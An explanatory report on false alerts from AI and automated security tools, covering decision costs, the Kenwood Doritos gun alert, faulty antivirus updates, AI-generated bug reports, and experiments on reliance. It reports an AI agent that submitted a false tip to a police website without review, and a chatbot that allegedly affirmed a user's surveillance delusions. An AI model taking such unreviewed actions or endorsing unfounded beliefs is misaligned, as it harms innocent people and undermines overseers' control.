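Suppose an adviser raises five false alerts for every true one, and the user cannot tell them apart. Lim and colleagues cite experiments by Bliss that found people respond to alarms in proportion to how likely they think the danger is. A user who did this would act on about one alert in six.

That is a poor strategy, even though it sounds like good calibration. Out of 60 alerts, ten are true, and the user acts on ten chosen more or less at random. On average, the user will fail to act on more than eight of the ten real threats. The table uses the earlier figures for changing a password and wiping a laptop.

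| What the user does | Real threats answered, of 10 | Total loss if alerts recommend a new password | Total loss if alerts recommend a wipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on every alert | 10 | $250 | $100,000 |
| Acts on one alert in six | 1.7 | $4,208 | $41,667 |
| Acts on none | 0 | $5,000 | $30,000 |

If all the alerts look equally likely to be true, matching is never the best choice, because whatever makes sense for one alert makes sense for all of them. The user should change the password after every alert, but never wipe the laptop because of an alert alone.

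Being able to tell true alerts from false ones would reduce losses compared with matching, but ignoring every alert would still be better. Someone who followed 93% of true alerts and 35% of false ones, like the students with the unreliable aid, would lose about $37,100 on wipes. Only about 35% of the alerts this person acted on would be true, and wiping is worthwhile only if at least 40% are.

### Home users and security analysts

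A home user may never see enough alerts to learn that one in six is true. After three alerts, there is a 58% chance that all were false, and after ten the chance is still 16%. Many users will therefore conclude that the adviser is useless before it has flagged a real threat.

Users also rarely find out which alerts were true. The students in the gauge experiment saw the screen flash green or red after every answer, but someone who wipes a laptop after an alert gets no such signal. If the alert was false and nothing bad happens, they may believe that the wipe saved them. Someone who ignores the same alert also sees nothing bad happen and concludes that the adviser was wrong, so both can come away thinking they made the right choice.

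Security analysts, who monitor an organisation's computers for attacks, can investigate alerts but may receive too many to check. If 200 alerts arrive in an eight-hour shift and each takes ten minutes, an analyst can check 48. The other 152 go unchecked however much the analyst trusts the system. Part of what people often call "alert fatigue" is a shortage of time, which neither a new design nor more trust would fix.

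For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic interviewed 21 people who worked in security operations centres. Most of the alerts the interviewees called false had correctly detected something unusual that turned out to have a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator doing their job. Like the understandable alarms in the driving simulator, these alerts may not destroy analysts' trust, but they still take up time. Diack, Blundell and Li studied air traffic control in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) and found that 99.9% of the alerts they reviewed were false. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73% reported a heavier workload and 38% said they were less aware of what was going on.

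AI could take over some of the work of checking alerts. Tilbury and Flowerday (2024), in *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, accept that the volume of alerts makes automation necessary but warn that automation increases the risk of automation bias. If an AI system filters the alerts, analysts who used to doubt too many of them may come to assume that the ones it removed were false.

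The best evidence of how analysts use chatbots is more reassuring. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked a language model over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with writing and with understanding technical data, such as an unfamiliar command. They generally made the important decisions themselves. That is harder for the laptop user, who asks the chatbot because they don't know what an attack looks like. The study recorded what analysts asked, so it cannot show how often they accepted a wrong answer.

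### The first alert and the tenth

The same person can trust an adviser's first alert too much and its tenth too little, even if the adviser is equally accurate throughout. The first alert gets the user's full attention because it is new, and the user has not yet seen the adviser make a mistake. If that alert is false and the user obeys it without checking, they may never find out. If a friend later recognises the program flagged in the fourth alert as a harmless printer utility, the user starts to doubt the other alerts. By the tenth, they may close the window before reading it.

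A chatbot words each alert differently, which might delay some of this habituation, so a user might still be reading at the tenth alert. If changes in a warning's appearance slow habituation, changes in its text may too, although Vance and colleagues did not test explanations written by a language model.

Reading an alert more closely would not necessarily help users judge it. Pham and colleagues describe a phishing experiment with more than 14,000 people in which Lain and colleagues found that detailed warnings worked no better than short ones. New wording could even make a repeated mistake more convincing. If the chatbot flags the printer utility in March because it starts with the computer, in May because it connects to the internet, and in July because it has an unfamiliar name, the user may think the evidence is growing. An identical message each time would at least make it obvious that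 nothing new had happened.

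## Real cases in which a false alert led to harm

The best-documented cases come from schools, hospitals and software projects, where other people could later work out what had gone wrong. A home user who wipes a laptop after a false alert about a printer utility may never learn that the alert was false, and the incident is unlikely to make the news. Few of the systems in the documented cases are full AI security advisers, because some only raise alerts and others act without asking anyone.

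### A bag of Doritos at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while waiting for a lift home from football practice. Omnilert, a program that searches the school's camera footage for guns, flagged him as possibly holding one. Police arrived with guns drawn, made him kneel, handcuffed him and searched him. He had no weapon. Allen later said he had wondered whether he was about to die (Tsui and Sottile, *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*).

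By then, officials had known for 17 minutes that there was no gun. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives these times:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety managers and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local station because it is after hours |
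| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives |

Omnilert's staff checked the image first and passed the alert on because the image "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson told The Baltimore Banner. The officials who saw it next recognised the mistake within two minutes and then cancelled the alert. Nobody should have acted on it after that, since the school district says that principals receive alerts only "for awareness purposes" and are not supposed to decide how to respond.

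But the principal did not notice the cancellation. Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner reported the findings in November 2025. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Investigators found that doing this on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, but reported noticing the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds.

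The students' lawyer, however, told WMAR-2 News that the principal overrode the cancellation (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*). The inspector general's account is more consistent with an oversight, although it is based partly on what the principal told investigators.

Someone who believes that a pupil may have a gun, and cannot reach the people responsible, has an understandable reason to call the police. Under the rule for acting, even a small chance of a shooting can justify a call, but only if the harm the call could cause is small. In this case, that harm included the risk that armed officers would shoot an unarmed teenager. According to the complaint described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), one officer thanked the students for not running away and said that running "would have been a real problem".

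### How the doubt disappeared

People described the alert with more certainty as they passed it on. The software flagged an image that might show a gun, and three officials then decided there was no gun. Police still arrived in response to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who knew only that would have had no reason to suspect a software error. The students allege that the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

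The system's record would also have justified considerable doubt about its alerts. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that then reached the district over two years, fewer than 1% required anyone to notify the police. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects needed to be reported to the police. The rest were not all false alerts, because some were replica weapons or things that deserved a closer look.

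According to the lawsuit, the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. One false alert cannot show that such a figure is badly calibrated. But if scores like this were typical of the alerts the district received, far more than 1% of those alerts should have needed the police.

Sending the alert to many people made this kind of mistake more likely. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. If each recipient independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of missing a cancellation and sending officers anyway, the chance of this happening at least once over 1,000 cancelled alerts would be about 10% with one recipient and 78% with 15. Adding reviewers helps only if one reviewer's rejection of an alert stops the others from acting on it.

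Charles County, also in Maryland, used the same product but sent alerts only to its security team. Its director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. But the director also described contacting parents whose children had been playing with toy weapons, so the director probably meant that the team had caught every false alert.

The inspector general recommended that Baltimore County review how many people receive alerts, have staff view them in Omnilert's app instead of in text messages, and hold training twice a year. The office could not confirm that earlier training took place, because the district provided no attendance records. The office also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

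Allen's family suspected racial bias, but the inspector general found none, reportedly reasoning that the software considers objects and movement and ignores race. An image system that is never given a person's race can still make more mistakes about people with darker skin, so investigators would have to compare false-alert rates across groups to check whether this one does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which testing the software could not answer.

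A month after the search, Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where it happened. He and his three friends sued Omnilert, the county, and school and police officials in November 2026. They say that officers handcuffed all four of them, though the first news reports mentioned only Allen. They want damages and a halt to the use of Omnilert until checks and training improve. The complaint also cites joking messages that the principal and the school's police officer allegedly exchanged afterwards, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

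Just after the incident, Omnilert said the process had "functioned as intended". In its response to the lawsuit, it apologised to the students and said that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

### Other false alerts about guns

A few weeks after the Kenwood search, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same county. Staff moved students to another area while officers searched the school and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. The harm seems to have been much smaller than at Kenwood because officers were searching a building and did not begin by pointing guns at one teenager.

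A human check also failed at a Florida middle school, which went into lockdown after software mistook a clarinet for a gun. Jacobs explains in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet* that the vendor, ZeroEyes, has analysts confirm each detection before it notifies a school or the police. The principal later asked parents to talk to their children about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon, which suggests that the student may have been holding the clarinet like a gun. If so, the analysts saw the same misleading image as the software, while someone at the school could have seen that it was a clarinet.

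Omnilert defends sending doubtful images for review by arguing that missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. Its system had already missed one in January 2025, when a student at Antioch High School in Nashville shot and killed a 16-year-old girl and then himself. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company said the gun was never in view of the cameras using its software. A lower threshold would therefore have produced more false alerts without catching this gun. An injured student has sued Omnilert, alleging that it did not adequately disclose such limitations.

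### Antivirus programs that removed needed files

Several people at Kenwood had a chance to stop the response, but antivirus software often acts before anyone has seen the alert. On 21 April 2010, McAfee sent customers an update that wrongly identified svchost.exe, a program Windows needs to run many of its background services, as a virus. On computers running one version of Windows XP, the antivirus software quarantined the file, and the computers then restarted over and over, as The Register's *Rogue McAfee update strikes police, hospitals and Intel* (2010) reported.

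McAfee withdrew the update and released a corrected one the same day. But many of the damaged computers had lost network access and could not download it, so administrators had to repair them by hand. One administrator reported in the comments on DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that almost all of 600 users' machines had gone down. At an assumed 15 minutes each, repairing 600 machines would take 150 hours.

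The disruption from the faulty McAfee update extended to the public. *Buggy McAfee Security Update Takes Down Windows XP Machines* (Prince, 2010) reports that emergency rooms in Rhode Island turned away patients without traumatic injuries and that police in Kentucky also had problems. McAfee said that the error affected 0.5% of its corporate customers, according to eWEEK's *McAfee AV Update Issue Should Make Businesses Consider Controlled Approach*, but even a very small share can include hospitals.

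Automatic action made the damage worse in two ways. If 600 employees had each received a message saying "svchost.exe may be a virus, delete it?", some would have deleted the file, but the first few failures would have warned the rest. Instead, the software made the same mistake on every vulnerable machine at about the same time, so nobody could be warned. It also removed a file the computers needed to receive the correction.

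Some administrators responded by trusting the product less. One commenter had set the scanner to ignore svchost.exe, which prevents another false alert about the file but also makes the scanner miss a real infection there. Another recalled dropping McAfee for a competitor after a similar update about ten years earlier.

A more recent case is closer to the laptop user's. On 30 April 2026, Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows, began flagging genuine DigiCert certificates as malware after an update. Windows uses these certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust, and Defender removed them from some computers. Microsoft had been trying to block malware signed with stolen credentials, but its detection rule was too broad, according to an answer on Microsoft Learn (2026).

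Some users reinstalled their operating system because they thought attackers had got into their computers, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026). This mistake would have been unusually hard to avoid, because Windows uses the flagged certificates, which had gone missing, to check programs' digital signatures. A careful user who tested the alert by checking signatures might have found genuine programs failing the check, and become more convinced that something was wrong.

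Microsoft corrected the rule within days. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates* quotes Microsoft's explanation that the alerts had been "mistakenly triggered". Anyone who had already reinstalled Windows because of the alerts would have done so unnecessarily.

### Reports of software flaws that did not exist

Software maintainers receive another kind of alert, a report that their code contains a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker could exploit). Like an AI security adviser, the report explains the danger and often recommends a fix. Maintainers can check the report by reading and running the code, so they are less likely than a home user to act on a false one, but they may have to spend hours finding out that it is false.

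The best-known case involves curl, a free data-transfer tool that programmers have built into billions of devices. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes an invented report in the slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). The report cited a function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen, and made-up output from a debugging tool. According to the slides, assessing a report takes hours to days, and saying "This isn't real" many times a day leads to burnout.

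For years curl paid rewards for reports of real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit whatever a chatbot produced. In January 2026 the project received seven reports in 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability, according to ITPro. Soon afterwards curl stopped paying rewards. The false alerts wasted time and exhausted the people who handled them, and honest researchers could no longer earn rewards from the project.

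Stenberg now says in *ignore the slop* (October 2026) that invented reports have been practically gone since the spring, even though AI plays some part in every report curl receives. The security company AISLE (2026) says its AI-based system found 18 of the 24 vulnerabilities that curl fixed in its October release. This claim comes from a press release, but the press release also quotes Stenberg praising the company's "detailed and accurate findings".

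People outside the project still urge Stenberg to ignore anything an AI has written. Doing so might have saved time in January, although even then he would have missed some real bugs. By October it would have left users exposed to real attacks. False alerts can make people distrust a source even after it has improved, especially if they do not see the newer reports.

AI vulnerability reports still contain exaggerations. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities to curl. The maintainers examined all 45, and Stenberg (2026) gives their verdicts in *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

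| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Of these alerts, 91% identified something that needed fixing, but only 11% identified a flaw that attackers could exploit, so a reader who took the word "vulnerability" at face value would usually have been wrong. The gap between the two figures is partly due to curl having recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The service had rated 44 of the 45 alerts as low in severity.

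The completely wrong report flagged correct code as vulnerable. Its recommended fix would have introduced that same vulnerability if someone had accepted it without checking.

Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small team. In mid-October, curl was receiving about ten a day, according to Stenberg's weekly email of October 24, 2026. The slides include an example from Contrast Security, a security software vendor, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan. The recipient bears nearly all of the expense unless the sender does some of the checking.

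### Criminals who exploit trust in AI services

Criminals also exploit people's trust in AI services. In December 2025 the security company Huntress described an attack on Mac users who had searched for help with routine problems, such as freeing up disk space. Some search results led to ChatGPT and Grok conversations that the attackers had prepared and shared publicly. Users who followed the instructions in these conversations installed software that stole their passwords.

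The pages were on the chatbots' real websites, so checking the address would have given false reassurance. Users had to judge the instructions themselves, which few people who need help freeing up disk space can do.

### When a chatbot agrees that someone is watching

A false alert can also start with the user. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the house they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut, and then killed himself. He had spent months telling ChatGPT about people who were supposedly watching him, and had posted some of the conversations online.

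Adams's estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December, and Soelberg's estate brought a separate case. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT affirmed Soelberg's beliefs that a printer in the house was a surveillance device and that his mother was monitoring him. OpenAI called the deaths heartbreaking and said it was improving how ChatGPT responds to signs of distress.

The Wall Street Journal had already reported one of the exchanges about the printer. Adams became angry when her son switched it off, and ChatGPT, which had no information from the printer itself, told him that her reaction was consistent with protecting a means of surveillance. The reply made her anger sound like confirmation. But her anger was almost no evidence of spying, because most people would be annoyed if someone switched off a printer they shared, whether or not they were spying.

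Soelberg also had a years-long history of mental illness, according to the Journal. People with psychosis often believe that someone is watching them, and did so long before chatbots existed. He might have held the same beliefs, and might have killed his mother, without ever using ChatGPT. The conversations cannot rule this out, and he chose which ones to post.

Such replies may still have made matters worse. A relative who is told that the printer is spying will usually express doubt, while a chatbot that agrees can seem like an impartial expert taking the user's side. But training chatbots to dismiss every such fear would put other users at risk, because some people who say that a partner is tracking their phone are right. A better reply would avoid confirming what the chatbot cannot verify, and take the person's distress seriously whether or not anyone is watching them.

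### How common such harm is

These cases show that false alerts can cause serious harm, and some show how, but they don't show how often it happens. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such events, relies heavily on journalists, so a false alert that no reporter hears about is unlikely to appear there. Its entry on Kenwood, *Incident 1250*, lists three news reports, and its entry on Parkville is *Incident 1267*.

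Baltimore County is unusual because we know roughly how many alerts there were. Staff received thousands from 2023 onwards, and news reports describe two false ones that led to police searches. On those figures, well under 1% of alerts caused serious public harm. The district also said it had shown a county councillor examples of alerts that helped prevent bad outcomes, but it did not publish them, so outsiders cannot weigh the benefits against the harm.

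We have even less evidence about home users. People who reinstalled Windows because of the DigiCert alerts could learn of their mistake because the error affected many computers and Microsoft admitted it. If a chatbot wrongly tells one person that a printer utility is spyware, no company issues a correction. Reported cases therefore probably leave out much of the harm that matters most here, but nobody knows how much.

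### An agent that sent a false tip to the police

An AI agent can also send a false alert without anyone deciding to. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that in July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was one of several unintended actions on real websites that the company found when it reviewed its evaluations and internal use of its models.

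The tip was marked as spam, and Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal. But a more convincing tip that named a real person could have led detectives to question someone innocent. The detectives would have had no obvious reason to suspect that the witness did not exist.

Nobody reviewed the tip before the model sent it. Anthropic took about two months to detect it and tell the police, who called the delay unacceptable. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At Kenwood, officials recognised the false alert within two minutes, which left 11 minutes for someone to make sure the principal knew, but an agent that acts by itself may leave people no time to intervene.

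## What makes users rely on correct alerts and question false ones

Unlike the agent that sent the false tip, most AI security advisers leave the final decision to a person. Designers have tried to improve that decision with confidence figures, cautious wording, delays and reminders that AI makes mistakes. A remedy works if people follow fewer false alerts and still follow the true ones, but many remedies only make people warier of every alert.

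### Relying less without relying better

In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo and colleagues gave 400 people two hard logic questions from an American law-school entrance test and two photographs of jars whose contents they had to estimate. People answered alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. Some saw the advice unchanged. Others saw a reminder to verify it, red and pink highlighting on low-confidence words, or an argument that didn't state the answer.

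The table covers only logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns follow from the first two.

| | Good advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right choices if half the advice is good | Right choices if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice unchanged | 66% | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 53% |
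| Answer not stated | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting cut over-reliance by 18 percentage points, but it also cut how often people followed good advice by 14 points. This shows how a remedy can reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance, which was the researchers' general conclusion. With an adviser that was right 90% of the time, people who saw the highlighting would make worse choices than people who saw nothing extra.

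The trade-off was clearer with the jars. When the advice left out the final sum, people moved towards a bad estimate in 57% of cases, compared with 85% when the advice included it, and towards a good estimate in 67%, compared with 91%.

The study may have been too small to detect modest improvements. On the logic questions, the ratio of the first column to the second rose with all three remedies, but only the increase with the reminder was statistically significant. The reminder had no clear effect on that ratio in the jar task. Perhaps it sent people back to the logic argument, where they could find a flaw, but didn't help with the jars because nobody can count hidden beans in a photograph. The reminder appeared with both good and bad advice, as did Skitka's "Verify" label, which did not help at all. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to stop noticing a fixed disclaimer.

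People's confidence was also a poor guide. On the logic questions, it rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they decided correctly.

### Showing how likely the alert is to be true

A detector that scores each item produces more information than a yes-or-no alarm conveys. The invented detector raised 590 alerts at its middle setting, and 179 of them would also have passed the strict setting. The adviser could therefore give the alerts two grades.

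| Grade | Alerts | True | Share true | Change a password? | Wipe without a backup? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probable threat | 179 | 80 | 45% | Yes | Yes |
| Possible threat | 411 | 15 | 4% | Yes | No |

Users who followed the last two columns would lose $4,975 if the alerts recommended new passwords and $258,000 if they recommended wipes. Those were the lowest losses for each action in the earlier comparison, where no single setting achieved both. People can now match the action to the probability, although the detector is no better than before.

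*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes something similar for security analysts. The software would show a calibrated probability and recommend investigating any alert above a threshold based on costs. It would also send every highly uncertain alert for investigation, whatever its probability. The paper compares this with an analyst who investigates only when the software reports at least 70% confidence. Under the rule for acting, a 70% threshold makes sense only if a needless investigation costs more than twice as much as missing a real attack, which must be rare.

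The comparison assumes analysts follow fixed rules, but real people may not use the figures that way. Home users should also be careful about copying the rule for uncertain alerts. An unsure analyst looks at more evidence, which at home means looking up the program's publisher rather than wiping the laptop.

Confidence figures also have to describe how confident the model is in its warning. Bo and colleagues highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. Such highlighting could draw attention to a harmless choice between "program" and "application" even when the model has very high confidence that the software is spyware. In their study, the highlighting also made people rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

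Words such as "may" are easier to write than figures, but readers could take "may be spyware" to mean a 4% chance or a 45% chance. Cautious wording helps people decide which alerts to trust only if it varies with the evidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched expressions of doubt to language models' internal probabilities, readers judged more accurately how likely the answers were to be correct.

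The laptop user would learn more from "I can't tell from the name alone" than from "This may be spyware", because the first identifies the missing evidence.

### Making people decide first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca et al., 2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accepted advice. The study analysed the choices of 199 people who looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

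| | Advice shown immediately | Decide, click or wait first | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | does not apply |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The hurdles made people follow wrong advice less often, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. Since three-quarters of the suggestions were right, the averages imply that accuracy on the questions with right suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. This rough calculation suggests a better trade-off than highlighting produced in the law-school test, because people lost some good advice but avoided considerably more bad advice.

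The three hurdles did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than the other two. People who saw the message "The AI is X% confident in its suggestion" on uncertain suggestions did about as well as those who saw only the explanation. Everyone in Bo and colleagues' experiment also decided first, including the people who then followed 56% of the wrong advice on logic questions.

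A first decision is also less useful when the person has nothing to base it on. Few people can recognise spyware from a file name, whereas most can recognise bread in a photograph. A chatbot could instead ask for facts, such as whether the user has recently installed a printer, before giving its verdict. That would be safer than asking for a guess, which a chatbot that tends to agree with users may repeat as a finding.

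### Reminding people that AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people imagined they were doctors and sorted pictures of tissue by whether they had more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled 50 of the 60 pictures correctly and made the same mistake on the other ten, which all had a 60–40 mix of colours.

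In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a more general reminder that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The table compares the pictures the AI got wrong with similarly mixed pictures it got right.

| | Errors when the AI was wrong, no reminder | With reminder | Errors when the AI was right, no reminder | With reminder |
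|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (students) | 29% | 13% | 5% | 7% |
| Experiment 2 (online) | 30% | 17% | 6% | 6% |
| Experiment 3 (online) | 35% | 32% | 3% | 5% |

In the first two experiments, people rejected more of the wrong advice and went on using the right advice, which is close to the ideal result. The third experiment used the same reminder as the second, with similar participants, but the reminder made almost no difference while the AI was advising. People who had no AI made errors on only 4% of the pictures that misled the other groups, so even those who had read the reminder did far worse on these pictures than they would have alone.

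The reminder may have had a delayed benefit. After the AI stopped giving advice, people who had read the reminder repeated the AI's mistake on 15% of the relevant pictures, while those who had not read it did so on 24%.

Vicente and Matute recommend stressing an AI's errors rather than its accuracy. In their first experiment, people who read "80% correct" made errors on 20% of the misleading pictures, compared with 13% for those who read "20% wrong", but a direct comparison of the two groups found no significant difference. They also found no clear evidence that people resisted false positives more or less than false negatives.

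The people who received no accuracy figure in the first experiment later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%. They had noticed that it made mistakes but still followed its wrong advice in many cases. All of them could also check the advice by looking at the picture, so the results are little evidence about reminders on alerts that users cannot check.

### What European law requires

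Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to stay aware of automation bias, understand the system's limits, and disregard or reverse its output. The article specifically mentions systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision. Their third experiment is a further reason to doubt that awareness will be enough.

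Most consumer advisers probably fall outside the article. "High-risk" mainly covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for listed uses, such as hiring, policing and scoring exams. A chatbot that answers a home user's question about a strange program is not on that list. The list does include safety components of critical infrastructure, but an explanatory passage in the Act excludes components used only for cybersecurity. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes from the duties it places on those who deploy AI, so nobody at home is required to oversee the chatbot.

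Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A staged response

An adviser could reduce the harm from false alerts even if users got no better at recognising them. It could recommend minor, reversible steps first, then an independent check, and major or irreversible steps only if the check supports the alert. Under the rule for acting, a weak alert can be enough to justify only the minor steps.

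For the laptop user, the chatbot's reply might be:

> I can't tell from the name whether this program is spyware. Some printer manufacturers install programs that behave like this. Don't wipe the laptop yet. Disconnect it from the internet and use your phone to change your email and bank passwords. Then open the file's properties and see who signed it. If it was your printer's manufacturer, the program is probably harmless. If you find no valid signature, ask someone you trust to examine it, and copy your photographs to an external drive before erasing anything.

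The sequence could save money on the 590 invented alerts. A second, independent check has the same error rates as the first and costs $20 in time. Backing up the photographs cuts the cost of a needless wipe from $2,000 to $200, as before.

| What users do | Needless wipes | Threats left in place | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alert | 0 | 100 | $300,000 |
| Wipe immediately, without a backup | 495 | 5 | $1,005,000 |
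| Back up, then wipe | 495 | 5 | $114,000 |
| Check, then wipe without a backup | 25 | 10 | $91,800 |
| Check, back up, then wipe | 25 | 10 | $46,800 |

The backup alone removes most of the loss from false alerts, even if the user fully believes them. The check then prevents most of the needless wipes, but it also marks about five real threats as safe.

The experiments on phishing warnings, text messages and bad computer advice gave people a single verdict or set of instructions, so they did not test this sequence. People following it might change a password, feel safer and stop. If about a quarter of the users with confirmed threats did so, checking first would be no better overall than backing up and wiping immediately. Delay could also do harm if the spyware kept working in the meantime, so the sequence starts with disconnecting the laptop. A trial could assign some people to the staged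 advice and others to a direct instruction, then count the needless wipes and the real threats left in place.

Even easy steps can be unsafe. Changing a password may endanger someone whose partner installed the spyware, so the chatbot should ask about that possibility before recommending the change.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of them bear directly on false alerts.

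OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) says models should try to prevent imminent harm without overstepping. In one example, a model watches live video of someone cooking. If the person walks away from a lit stove, the model should stay silent because a warning would be premature, but if black smoke then rises from the pan, it should speak up. In another, a stranger outside the house frightens a user. The model may advise calling the emergency services but should not contact the police itself.

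These examples concern physical danger, and it is unclear how far the rule extends to a suspected spyware infection, but the rules on honesty clearly apply. OpenAI wants models to be open about their confidence and the side effects of their advice, so a model that recommends wiping a laptop should mention that the user could lose the photographs on it. Models should not manipulate users or steer them by selective emphasis, and they should acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing unfounded beliefs, such as Soelberg's about the printer.

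Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on general principles and the model's judgement. Claude should express neither more nor less confidence than it has. It may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, so it could describe spyware in frightening terms if the evidence supported that. Anthropic also tells Claude to consider whether a harm is reversible and to respect people's right to make risky choices about their own lives. A chatbot following these rules could explain why wiping the laptop seems premature, then help a user who still wanted to do it.

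Both companies also try to discourage excessive caution. Anthropic treats unhelpful answers as having real downsides, and objects to deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy or placate people. A chatbot that called everything "potentially concerning" would break that rule even if it never said anything false.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's test of how well its models comply with its Model Spec. The test used 596 prompts covering 225 parts of the spec, and an answer counted as compliant if it scored 6 or 7 out of 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

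This is encouraging but weak evidence about security alerts. OpenAI tested its own models and used one of them, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. The test had fewer than three prompts for each part of the rules, and the published results include no separate figure for security alerts. The test also left out images and agents, so it did not cover the video of the stove. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts do not reflect how often situations arise or how much they matter. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution and says it reports such gaps when it documents its models.

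### When cautious warnings do more harm

Cautious wording can cost more in missed threats than it saves in false alerts. Suppose it lowers compliance with true alerts by a percentage points and with false alerts by b points. As before, v is the share of alerts that are true, C the cost of acting needlessly and L the loss that acting prevents. The wording is worthwhile when

b / a > vL / ((1 − v)C)

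The table shows how many times larger the fall in compliance with false alerts must be than the fall with true ones.

| Recommended action | If 16% of alerts are true | If 95% are true |
|---|---|---|
| Change a password | 19 | 1,900 |
| Wipe without a backup | 0.3 | 28.5 |

Highlighting produced a ratio of about 1.3 in the logic test. If people responded to alerts the same way, highlighting would help only when a poor adviser recommends a drastic step (the bottom-left case). As advisers become more accurate, general caution becomes harder to justify, even for drastic steps. If current models already recognise most threats correctly, there is a good case for plain warnings.

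An example in OpenAI's rules supports this objection. When a user reports a strong smell of gas in the kitchen, the approved reply is that "you might consider leaving the area immediately". Leaving takes a minute and staying could be fatal, so the user should go even if a leak is unlikely. The model should therefore recommend leaving without hedging, even though it has reason to be unsure whether there is a leak.

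Training chatbots to sound calmer could also produce more missed threats. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested language models on cases where American forecasters had issued a real alert. Without access to the alert data, the models gave falsely reassuring answers in 26 of 69 cases (38%). These answers described ordinary conditions or said there was no immediate threat, without denying that an alert existed. A reader could easily take them as permission to carry on. Like the laptop user's chatbot, the models lacked the relevant information, and admitting this would have been safer. The experiment did not compare cautious warnings with plain ones, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

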